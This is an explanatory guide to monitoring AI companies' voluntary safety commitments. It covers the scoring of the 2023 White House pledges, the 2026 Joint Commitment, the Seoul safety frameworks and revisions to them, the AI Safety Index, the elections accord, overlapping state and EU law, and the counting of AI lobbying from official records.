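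The published method has no step in which companies could see their scores and object. For an earlier check, published by MIT Technology Review in 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Such answers are weak evidence on their own, but a chance to respond would have let companies point to documents that the search had missed. Some might also have published new documents to gain a point, which would have been useful too.

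### The scores

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators out of 30, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than the rest. The mean was 53%, or 256 points out of 480, though the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 52%.

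Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Anthropic was the only company to indicate having a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who plans to steal the weights. No company passed on helping citizens understand AI.

All of this describes what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The scores are still the best starting point for repeating the exercise, but they don't show what a company did in 2025 or 2026.

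### What a zero means

A zero means that the scorers did not find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting, which accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, obliged companies to publish anything. On the other 23, a company could do everything it had promised without publishing any evidence of it, and score zero. On those seven, publishing nothing is much closer to a breach, because companies had promised to publish.

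Wang and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that these were prominent public pledges and that companies had spoken in favour of transparency. It also has a practical justification, because if scorers treated silence as compliance, the companies that published least would score best. The rule is a good way to compare disclosure, but it does not measure conduct, so a mean of 53% does not show that companies kept about half of their promises.

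Securing model weights is the hardest case because a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief. The researchers accept this but note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

A score of one can also mislead. Because the evidence came only from the companies, a firm could keep its point even if reporters had shown that its practice was different. The scorers also gave credit for helpful steps when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

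A monitor who wants to measure conduct needs at least three codes: public evidence that the company kept the promise, public evidence that it broke the promise, and no public evidence either way. Evidence of a broken promise would usually have to come from the press reports, leaks and outside tests that this study excluded.

### How much the scoring rules matter

Every indicator counts equally, so a commitment with more indicators counts for more. Public reporting makes up 23% of a company's score and rewards for reporting flaws make up only 7%, though the pledge does not rank one above the other. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the mean score would fall from 53% to 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google, by 74% to 72%. OpenAI would still rank first and Apple last.

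A company's score also depends on how much each indicator within a commitment counts. The commitment on model weights has three indicators: secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A monitor most worried about insider threats might give the detection programme half of the marks and each of the others a quarter. Another might reasonably give half to access limits. The table shows revised scores for the five companies that earned points on this commitment for something they had published.

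| Company | Equal weights | Insider programme counts half | Access limits count half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| Google | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 50% | 75% |

Changing the weights alone can move Anthropic from a tie for first place to a clear lead or a clear deficit. The average for the 15 companies other than Palantir barely moves. It is 18% with equal weights, 15% if the insider programme counts half, and 18% if access limits count half. Ten of the 15 score zero on all three indicators, so no choice of weights can raise their scores. The finding that most signatories had published nothing adequate on model-weight security is therefore solid, but the order of the leaders depends on the scorer's priorities.

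How Palantir is scored affects the results more than any of these weights. As far as the researchers know, the company does not build frontier models, so the detailed tables give it full marks by default for protecting model weights. The average is then 23%, with ten companies at zero. The abstract instead counts Palantir as a zero, which produces the better-known figures of 17% and 11 companies.

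The same default explains the high average for labelling AI-generated content. Only eight of the 16 companies made audio or image models, and the others generally passed because the promise did not apply to them. Seven of Palantir's 14 points came from promises that did not apply. If scorers drop those indicators and divide by the 23 that remain, Palantir's score falls from 47% to 30%. Anthropic got four points this way, and its score falls only from 80% to 77%. Leaving out indicators that do not apply seems fairer, though it means scoring companies on slightly different sets of indicators.

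Splitting a sentence can also change what it requires. Under the fourth commitment, companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". The rubric scores these options as separate indicators, so a company that did only one gets 50%, even though on a plain reading it kept its promise. Eight companies did at least one. If either option earns full marks, the average for this commitment rises from 34% to 50%.

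Vague wording leaves scorers to decide how strict to be, and they may be stricter in some cases than in others. Microsoft and OpenAI launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. OpenAI got no point for the fund on the pledge to help citizens understand AI, because the fund aimed to explain AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact. That reading of the pledge is literal, and much stricter than the one that let Meta pass on protecting children. A more generous scorer would have given OpenAI 87%.

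These faults don't make it a poor study. Others can find them because the researchers published enough detail, which few monitors do. A gap of three or four points between two companies means very little, but the 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple would persist under any reasonable change to the scoring rules.

### The 2026 Joint Commitment as a checklist

A monitor can apply the same procedure to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported that nobody had announced a mechanism to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation that left other questions unanswered.

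The pledge's text is public. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the fourth layer, a board committee that receives reports from the company's teams and outside reviewers. It also reports that the companies separately promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and share best practices.

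One wrong word in a news report can ruin an indicator based on it. Duball reports that the companies promise models will not access technical systems "in intended ways", but the word in the pledge is "unintended".

The four layers can be divided into 14 indicators. The last column shows whether an outsider could check each one if the company makes ordinary announcements but does not open its files.

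| Layer | Indicator | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training | No |
| Internal controls | Controls do the same once a model is in use | In part, by testing the released model |
| Internal controls | Controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | In part, from published test results |
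| Internal controls | Models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | In part, since an incident may become public |
| Internal team | A team has the job of checking the controls | Yes |
| Internal team | The company has empowered that team | No |
| Internal team | The team makes sure that problems are fixed | No |
| Outside assessment | The company has engaged an external auditor or evaluator | Yes |
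| Outside assessment | The assessor is independent | In part, if it discloses its business ties |
| Outside assessment | The assessment covers controls, monitoring and detection | In part, if someone publishes its scope |
| Board committee | The board has designated a committee | Yes |
| Board committee | The committee is independent | In part, from its members' names and other jobs |
| Board committee | The committee receives reports from teams and assessors | No |
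| Board committee | The committee makes sure that problems are dealt with | No |

Only three indicators get a plain yes, and all three are about whether something exists. With equal weights, a company could score 21% by announcing a team, an auditor and a committee, even if none of them did any work. It could raise its score by publishing more, but none of the four layers requires it to publish anything. An outsider who scored the companies under the 2023 rules would again measure disclosure.

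The indicator on hacking is unusual because outsiders are more likely to see a failure than a success. A year without a reported incident might mean only that nobody noticed one. By the day after the signing, OpenAI was facing a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That breach came before the pledge, so it cannot count against OpenAI under this test, but a similar incident now would be evidence of a broken promise.

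Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, aimed at the right companies and open to public verification. The Joint Commitment does best at targeting the right companies, since it addresses those that train and deploy frontier models and includes no image-labeling promises for firms that don't make images. Its wording is hardly more precise than the 2023 wording. "Robust" controls and an "empowered" team can be read in many ways, and "areas like cybersecurity" is an open-ended list. For verification, the researchers suggested that companies report on each commitment six months after signing. A monitor could ask the six signatories for such a report by the end of March 2027.

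### Who counts as an independent auditor

"Independent" is the word in the Joint Commitment that most needs a definition. Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the text does not specify who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the commitment through assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks.

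Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do it. The same is true of the auditor who wrote Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. But anyone can see the gap in the text, regardless of who would profit from closing it.

Desai's suggestions are also easy to turn into indicators. A monitor could ask whether the assessor disclosed its business relationships with the company before starting, whether it helped build what it is assessing, whether its report states what it left out, and whether anyone independent reviewed its work. These are yes-or-no questions that a company could answer without revealing security secrets.

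The government and the companies have since added some dates, which the White House published in a statement after they met on 3 December 2026. The six companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

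The statement helps answer a question press accounts had left open: whether the companies have to hire an auditor or merely arrange an evaluation. The September text allows an "auditor or evaluator". In December, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that paid a laboratory to test its models might satisfy the September wording but not, on a literal reading, the December one. The auditor's task has also changed slightly, from assessing whether the company's controls work to monitoring the safety of its models. A careful coder would record the two versions as separate dated entries.

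The dates make some of the 14 indicators testable. From 1 January a monitor can ask each company for the name of its auditor and record a pass or "no public evidence". The board meeting is a weaker test, because companies pledged only to aim to hold one, and a company that tries and fails has still kept its pledge. Minimum internal standards are weaker still, since each company can presumably decide what the minimum is, and outsiders may never read the standards.

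The December statement also lists SpaceX where the September text had xAI. Both are Elon Musk's companies, and Stan treats SpaceX as one of the original six signatories. A tracker needs a note linking the two names, or it will show one company dropping out and another joining. The note should also record which company's board is supposed to provide the committee.

### When outsiders cannot read the text

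All of this requires the text of the pledge. In September 2026 more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). They almost certainly meant the framework for vetting models that the White House had decided in August to keep private.

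It is unclear whether the White House has since released the framework. The Joint Commitment, published three weeks after the letter, is a separate document and did not meet the request.

Without the text, a monitor cannot complete the first step of splitting a promise into indicators, or tell whether a company's published policy addresses that promise. The monitor can still record that the framework exists, when officials described it and which companies reportedly attended the meetings. Descriptions from unnamed sources might support a few provisional indicators, but a source may be describing a draft, and outsiders could not tell if the government later changed the terms.

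The rule that missing evidence scores zero should not apply to a confidential scheme. In the 2023 study, every company could read the promises and decide what to publish about them. A company in a confidential scheme may not be free to publish anything, and outsiders have not been able to tell it which evidence they want. Giving the companies zeros would blame them for a decision that the White House made. The entry should be "not assessable: text withheld", with the name of whoever withheld it.

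The same entry should apply when a company announces that it has complied with the framework in full. Outsiders cannot disprove the announcement, so it deserves no credit in a score. Companies that really do comply also lose out, because they cannot prove it to outsiders.

The government may have sound reasons for some of the secrecy. A framework for vetting models could describe tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, and publishing the exact questions might help a developer train a model to pass them, or show an attacker where to look. This concern applies only to the tests, so the White House could publish what companies must do, by when and who checks, and keep the test questions in a confidential annex. Monitors could then write most of their indicators and mark the rest as withheld.

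## Following commitments as deadlines pass and texts are rewritten

Scores like those of Wang and colleagues describe a single moment. A tracker follows the same promises over time, so it can show which companies later published more and which dropped a promise they had been keeping. Its maintainers note when each promise falls due, save every version of the text using the archiving methods described earlier, and record when a company breaks a promise.

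### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, suit this kind of tracking because one part had a deadline. The sixteen first signatories promised, in the text released by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies also committed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They could change their approach later, but they promised to explain any change and their reasons publicly.

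Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed just before the deadline, according to a 7 February report by the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The September 2024 copy of the list therefore correctly omitted Nvidia, but a tracker that never rechecked the official page would still omit it.

The Midas Project (2025) graded the first sixteen signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and announced the results on 19 February. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, and the thresholds were vague even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, reports that, by the tracker's results, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

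The Midas Project's announcement names only three of the ten: Meta, Mistral and xAI. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list METR began that February, helps identify the other seven. The table shows the status of all twenty signatories while xAI's framework was still a draft.

| What the company had published | First sixteen signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
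| A draft | xAI | none |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung | none |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The two records are consistent, because the ten of the first sixteen that had published a framework or a draft match the total of six that fully met the pledge and four that partly met it. The six that had published neither are probably the ones that fell short, and may also be the ones that got an F, though that is an inference from matching totals. "Ten of sixteen published a framework" and "ten of sixteen broke part of the pledge" are both fair summaries, but they describe different groups of ten, with Meta and xAI in both.

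xAI replaced its draft with a framework dated 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published one by June 2026. For them the tracker's most useful entry is how late they are, which was then almost sixteen months.

The February 2025 grades are out of date for the largest companies, because Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all replaced the frameworks they had at the deadline. The grades are still a good record of what those companies had delivered by then, but they don't apply to the current versions.

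### Twelve frameworks, unequal promises

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published frameworks. The first edition, in August 2024, covered three, and the December 2025 edition covered twelve. The same twelve companies were already on METR's list when xAI had only a draft, so the number grew around the deadline and then stopped growing. This is decent evidence, but not proof, that a deadline gets companies to publish. Some may have planned to publish anyway, and new laws were also on the way.

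METR checks each framework for nine elements. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards apply.

By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks include a condition for halting deployment, and eight include one for halting development. Six have both (those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), while Cohere's has neither. The strictest sentence of the Seoul pledge covers both development and deployment, so only half of the frameworks addressed it in full.

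METR warns that it may have overlooked something and that it describes the frameworks without judging them. Its table also records only that a condition is present, so a firm promise and a heavily qualified one get the same entry.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) goes into more detail, scoring twelve developers on 65 criteria each and giving quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. The forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* found this kind of reading missing when the companies signed in Seoul. It complained that people noticed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether the companies followed them.

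### Comparing two versions

Frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4. Five of the nine date from February 2026 or later.

A monitor comparing two versions first matches clauses by what they do, because section numbers and headings move. For each clause, the monitor records what triggers it, what the company must do, who decides, and what exceptions apply. A change in any of these can matter more than a page of new text. For instance, replacing "will" with "may" makes a duty optional, and a new exception can cancel a promise even when its main sentence stays the same.

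Exceptions were already common in the frameworks that companies published for the Seoul deadline. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta promised protection against hacking as far as was "commercially practicable".

If a clause has disappeared, the monitor has to look for it in the company's other documents before calling it deleted. The monitor then reads the company's list of changes and codes each clause as stronger, weaker, moved or only reworded. A second person should code the same clauses without seeing the first set of codes, since deciding whether a clause is weaker is partly a matter of judgement.

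Meta's framework shows why the exact words matter. In the version that METR quotes, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta published a new framework in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. The summary does not list stopping development as an option, but a monitor would need to search the whole new framework before coding the promise as deleted.

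Version numbers also help catch mistakes. The Institute's grading sheets cover evidence up to 3 June 2026 but use version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy. METR lists version 3.3 under May, so the reviewers seem to have graded a text that Anthropic had already replaced, though the newer version may not have changed anything important.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy is the clearest case of a company weakening a pledge to pause. Anthropic made the change in version 3.0, in February 2026. The table compares version 2.2, as METR describes and quotes it, with version 3.2, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes it.

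| Clause | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Each capability threshold has "Required Safeguards", intended to bring risk down to acceptable levels | Anthropic separates what it will do itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | Halt deployment and development | Consider a pause, depending partly on competitors |
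| Grounds for going ahead | The required safeguards are in place | The remaining risk, and in some cases how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors' |

The new version adds a check on decisions to go ahead, which Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve. If the comparison with competitors "plays a major role" in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve it too. Anthropic also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months.

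Anthropic reasons that its competitors would create some "unavoidable" risk even if it stopped alone, and that its own models might add relatively little to that risk. Its policy therefore presents the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it hopes to advance through example, research and advocacy. The company has also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but the Institute notes that this would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

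One of the Institute's reviewers answered that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers found that other developers had the same condition, which lets a company apply its rules less strictly when competitors don't apply similar ones. If every company reasons this way, none has to stop, because each can point to the others.

Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would do little to reduce the total risk. But the old promise was still useful because outsiders knew what the company had said it would do regardless of its rivals. To check the new promise, outsiders would need to know how well the rivals' safeguards work, and much of that is secret. The board and the trust may know more, but their approval is still an internal check.

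A tracker should code this change as "weakened" rather than "broken", because breaking the old promise would have meant carrying on with a model that had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. The Seoul pledge makes no exception for competitors' behaviour, but it lets companies revise their approach if they publish their reasons. A monitor should therefore keep separate entries for the change of text, the published reason and any later decision that the old text would have ruled out.

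Two monitors reached different conclusions about version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. METR counted it as having conditions for halting both deployment and development, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI had rolled back its commitments. Both readings are defensible. METR recorded the halting conditions, but the reviewers gave more weight to an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. Before doing so, OpenAI must show that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developers'.

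### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index is the fourth, and the Institute publishes two a year. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release.
- **Current harms** (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4) follows a set of indicators developed by SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management.
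- **Existential safety** (4) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10) covers published specifications, incident reports, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

The Institute chose the companies mainly by how capable their models were, using a public leaderboard from 11 April 2026, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It collected company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June. For technical safety research, it also used the tracker AI Lab Watch, which was last updated in September 2025, and added newer work itself.

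On 20 April the Institute sent the companies a 35-question survey on topics they rarely publish information about, such as whistleblowing rules and how far outside testers depend on them financially. Five companies replied. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that ignores it scores lower on that indicator and loses a chance to supply evidence for other indicators.

Seven outside experts then used the evidence to grade every company from A to F, each in the domains they knew best. They graded against a fixed standard rather than comparing the companies with each other, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

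| Company | Previous edition | July 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D | yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | no |
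| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | no |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | no |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | no |

One sentence in the Future of Life Institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but the C in the table is almost certainly right. A C+ requires a score of at least 2.3, which OpenAI did not reach, and every other company in the table meets the minimum score for its overall grade.

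Four companies got a lower grade than in the previous edition, three stayed level and only Meta improved. These changes reflect more than conduct, because the Institute added two indicators on current harms, one for serious incidents and one for military use, and a new expert joined the panel. xAI, which had taken part in the survey before, also did not reply this time. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so its lower grade means very little by itself. The gap of more than two grade points between Anthropic and Mistral is much harder to attribute to small differences in scoring.

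Reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-ranked companies, had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. This finding does not depend on small differences in the averages. A reader who looked only at the grades would miss it, because two of the four companies held steady and one improved.

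Five of the nine companies had published a framework, but reviewers found few measurable thresholds and little independent oversight. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. Google DeepMind's framework does not identify who can stop a release, and neither it nor Meta's describes an audit. Anthropic's framework commits the company to a yearly outside review, but only of whether it followed its own procedures.

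Because reviewers set their own weights, an expert can give little credit for a long policy that doesn't address the main risk, which isn't possible with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. But the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't rerun the Index with different weights, although they can do this with the scores that Wang and colleagues published. They can read the evidence and the averages but can't fully trace how the reviewers got from one to the other.

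The Institute acknowledges that it must take companies' official reports as truthful, and that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies reveal too little about this. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the Index penalises open models, whose business users can add their own safety controls. That objection could justify different questions about safeguards in use, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, since that promise makes no exception for open models.

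### Writing to the companies

A monitor can also ask companies about their commitments. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 names, counting Microsoft and its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub separately. The signatories made eight commitments, including detecting deceptive content, educating the public and being open about their own policies.

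The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, checked these commitments a year later. It used companies' replies to a letter that Senator Mark Warner sent in May 2024, their updates on the accord's website from that September, and their replies to the Center's own emails. The Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 85% of the companies gave the senator some information, fewer than half sent an update for the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Center.

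Correspondence that the Brennan Center (2025) released shows how such an enquiry works in practice. On 18 December 2024, the Center sent each company any links it had found to the company's existing reporting, and asked for specific actions under each numbered commitment and for public evidence. The Center gave the deadline as "Monday, January 16th", but 16 January was a Thursday, so the chip designer Arm had to ask which day it meant.

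ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, replied within hours and pointed to an update it had already published. Google replied a day late. For the elections accord, it also pointed to an update it had already published, but it addressed the White House commitments, which the Center had also asked about, one by one. Amazon replied twelve days late, after staff absences, with a statement that describes security, red-teaming and watermarks in general terms and does not mention elections.

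The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met. According to its appendix, the Center took the companies' claims as true without checking them against outside evidence. It exempted companies from promises that did not fit their products, so Arm did not need a policy on deceptive posts. For the overall rating, it used each company's best result from the three rounds.

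More detail could raise a rating. Google wrote in its website update that it supported media literacy, and the Center rated its public education commitment as partly met. Google told Senator Warner about election information panels and a €25 million contribution, and the same commitment counted as met. Google may have done the same work in both cases, so these ratings, like the White House scores, measure disclosure.

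The "not met" ratings also need careful reading, because almost two-thirds of them (65.5%) went to companies that had sent no report at all in that round. The rest went to companies that had reported but skipped the commitment. No company had specifically promised to answer the Brennan Center, and some of the Center's emails went to general press addresses a week before Christmas. But the signatories had promised to be open with the public, and a company that used none of its three chances to do so had at least neglected that promise.

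On average, the reports covered about two-thirds of the eight commitments. Many lacked detail, and outsiders could verify little in any of the rounds. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, told CyberScoop that he had searched the replies to Senator Warner for any number showing an effect on the threat and found none (*Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics*).

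The Brennan Center concluded that voluntary promises were no substitute for enforceable government regulation. It recommended that future accords include standard reporting requirements and a common fund, paid for by signatories, for independent audits. The reporting requirements would help most with the weakness in the Center's own method, which gave it little basis for comparing companies because each had chosen what to report.

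An enquiry gives companies a chance to correct the record before a monitor publishes. It works best when the monitor asks every company the same numbered questions, sends a reminder and publishes the full replies. The monitor should record "no reply" as its own entry, with the date of the request and the address it was sent to.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Some promises in safety frameworks now overlap with law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to large frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

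The table lists some of the duties most useful to a tracker, as quoted by METR and in the appendix to the Future of Life Institute's Index.

| Instrument | Duty | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish a framework and comply with it; review it every year; publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | The framework, the dates and the justification |
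| RAISE Act, New York | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | Little, unless the incident becomes public |
| SB 315, Illinois | Hire a third party every year to audit compliance | Whether the company names an auditor |
| EU code of practice | Record how and why the framework changed; give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days | A summary, if the company has to publish one |

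When a sentence disappears from a purely voluntary framework, a monitor can only publish the finding and ask the company about it. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, so a missing justification on day 31 is a possible breach of the law. Whether a change is "material" will be harder to settle, and a clause-by-clause comparison of the two versions is good evidence on that question.

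The duty to comply matters even more, because a company that ignores its own published framework may now be breaking the law. But the law lets the company write much of that framework, including the thresholds, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer promises that are easy to keep. A company could weaken its text and publish a proper justification without breaking the law, and a tracker that recorded only violations would miss the change.

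Companies may also keep separate documents for legal requirements and voluntary promises. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework covers harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, close to the thresholds in the state laws. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" only for far more extreme events, such as threats to human existence. A tracker has to follow both documents and show which one contains each promise. Otherwise it might report that Anthropic had dropped a rule when the company had moved it to the other document, or that a voluntary aim was legally binding.

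A company can have a legal duty to do something it has not promised to do. OpenAI told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, but SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Company policy and legal duties therefore need separate columns, so that OpenAI is marked down for lacking a policy but still shown as having to report.

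A regulator may see more than the public does under the EU code. Mistral signed the code, so it should give the AI Office a full framework, but it has to publish only a summary, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce risks. Mistral could therefore comply with the code and still fail to publish the framework it promised in Seoul. Meta declined to sign, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the three Chinese companies in the Index have taken no public position. Companies that did not sign still have to follow the AI Act where it applies to them.

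Monitors also need to be more careful with their wording, because saying that a company broke the law, unlike saying that it broke a voluntary promise, is an accusation that a court or regulator may have to settle. METR warns that a gap between a company's framework and a legal requirement does not necessarily show non-compliance. The law may not cover that company, the duty may not have started, or the missing text may be in another document. Until a court or regulator decides, the entry should give the legal provision, the date the duty began and the evidence, and describe the breach as "possible".

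## Counting lobbying from official records

Companies that sign voluntary commitments also lobby on laws that could make similar promises binding. To compare a company's commitments with its lobbying, a monitor needs to know how much the company lobbies and what it asks for. US records show the amount fairly well but give little detail about the requests. In the European Union, the amount tends to be harder to establish, but more is known about the requests because outsiders can sometimes obtain the papers that companies sent to officials.

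### What a US filing contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists to report to Congress within 20 days of the end of each quarter. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client. Each report gives one total for the quarter, either the firm's income from the client or the organisation's own spending on lobbying. The filer also picks broad issues from a fixed list, such as taxes, trade or defence. For each one, the filer describes the specific issues in free text and names the lobbyists who worked on them and the parts of government they contacted. Filers don't have to disclose which officials they met, or whether they wanted a bill to pass or fail.

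Lobbying filings have no separate category for AI. *Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the US advocacy group Public Citizen, found that organisations lobbying on AI chose another category and mentioned AI in the free-text description. Anyone counting AI lobbying therefore has to search those descriptions, and will miss lobbying that filers described in other terms. For example, a company that writes "energy infrastructure" may mean data centres, the large computing sites that run AI models, but Tanglis and O'Grady left the phrase out because it covers so much else.

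Some filings name specific bills, so they can be counted by bill. E&E News' *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* reports that more than a dozen filings mentioned the GRID Act, a Senate bill that would make new data centres build their own power generation. A mention shows interest in a bill, but doesn't establish that the filer opposes it. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, was also lobbying on data centres, and environmental groups have supported some of the bills.

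### Public Citizen's count

Tanglis and O'Grady used House of Representatives records for 2020 through 2025. They flagged lobbying if the disclosure mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and systems, or data centres. They also searched for variants such as "A.I." and a few related terms, including large language models and facial recognition. Of the lobbyists they found for 2025, 90% matched on artificial intelligence or a variant of it.

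Public Citizen did not search for data centres for its 2024 report on the same subject, so the totals for earlier years are lower than those in the new report. Comparing a starting figure from the old report with an end figure from the new one would overstate the growth.

The form links each lobbyist to a particular issue, so a search can count only the lobbyists linked to the paragraph that mentions AI or, more loosely, everyone listed in the filing. Tanglis and O'Grady don't specify in their published method which they did, and the looser match would give a higher count.

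The report also merges some subsidiaries with their parent companies, counting the self-driving car company Waymo as Google and the software firm Red Hat as IBM. This reduces the number of clients. It can also reduce the number of lobbyist-client pairs, because a lobbyist who works for both Google and Waymo is counted as having one client instead of two. The report gives examples but no full list, so anyone repeating the count would probably get slightly different totals.

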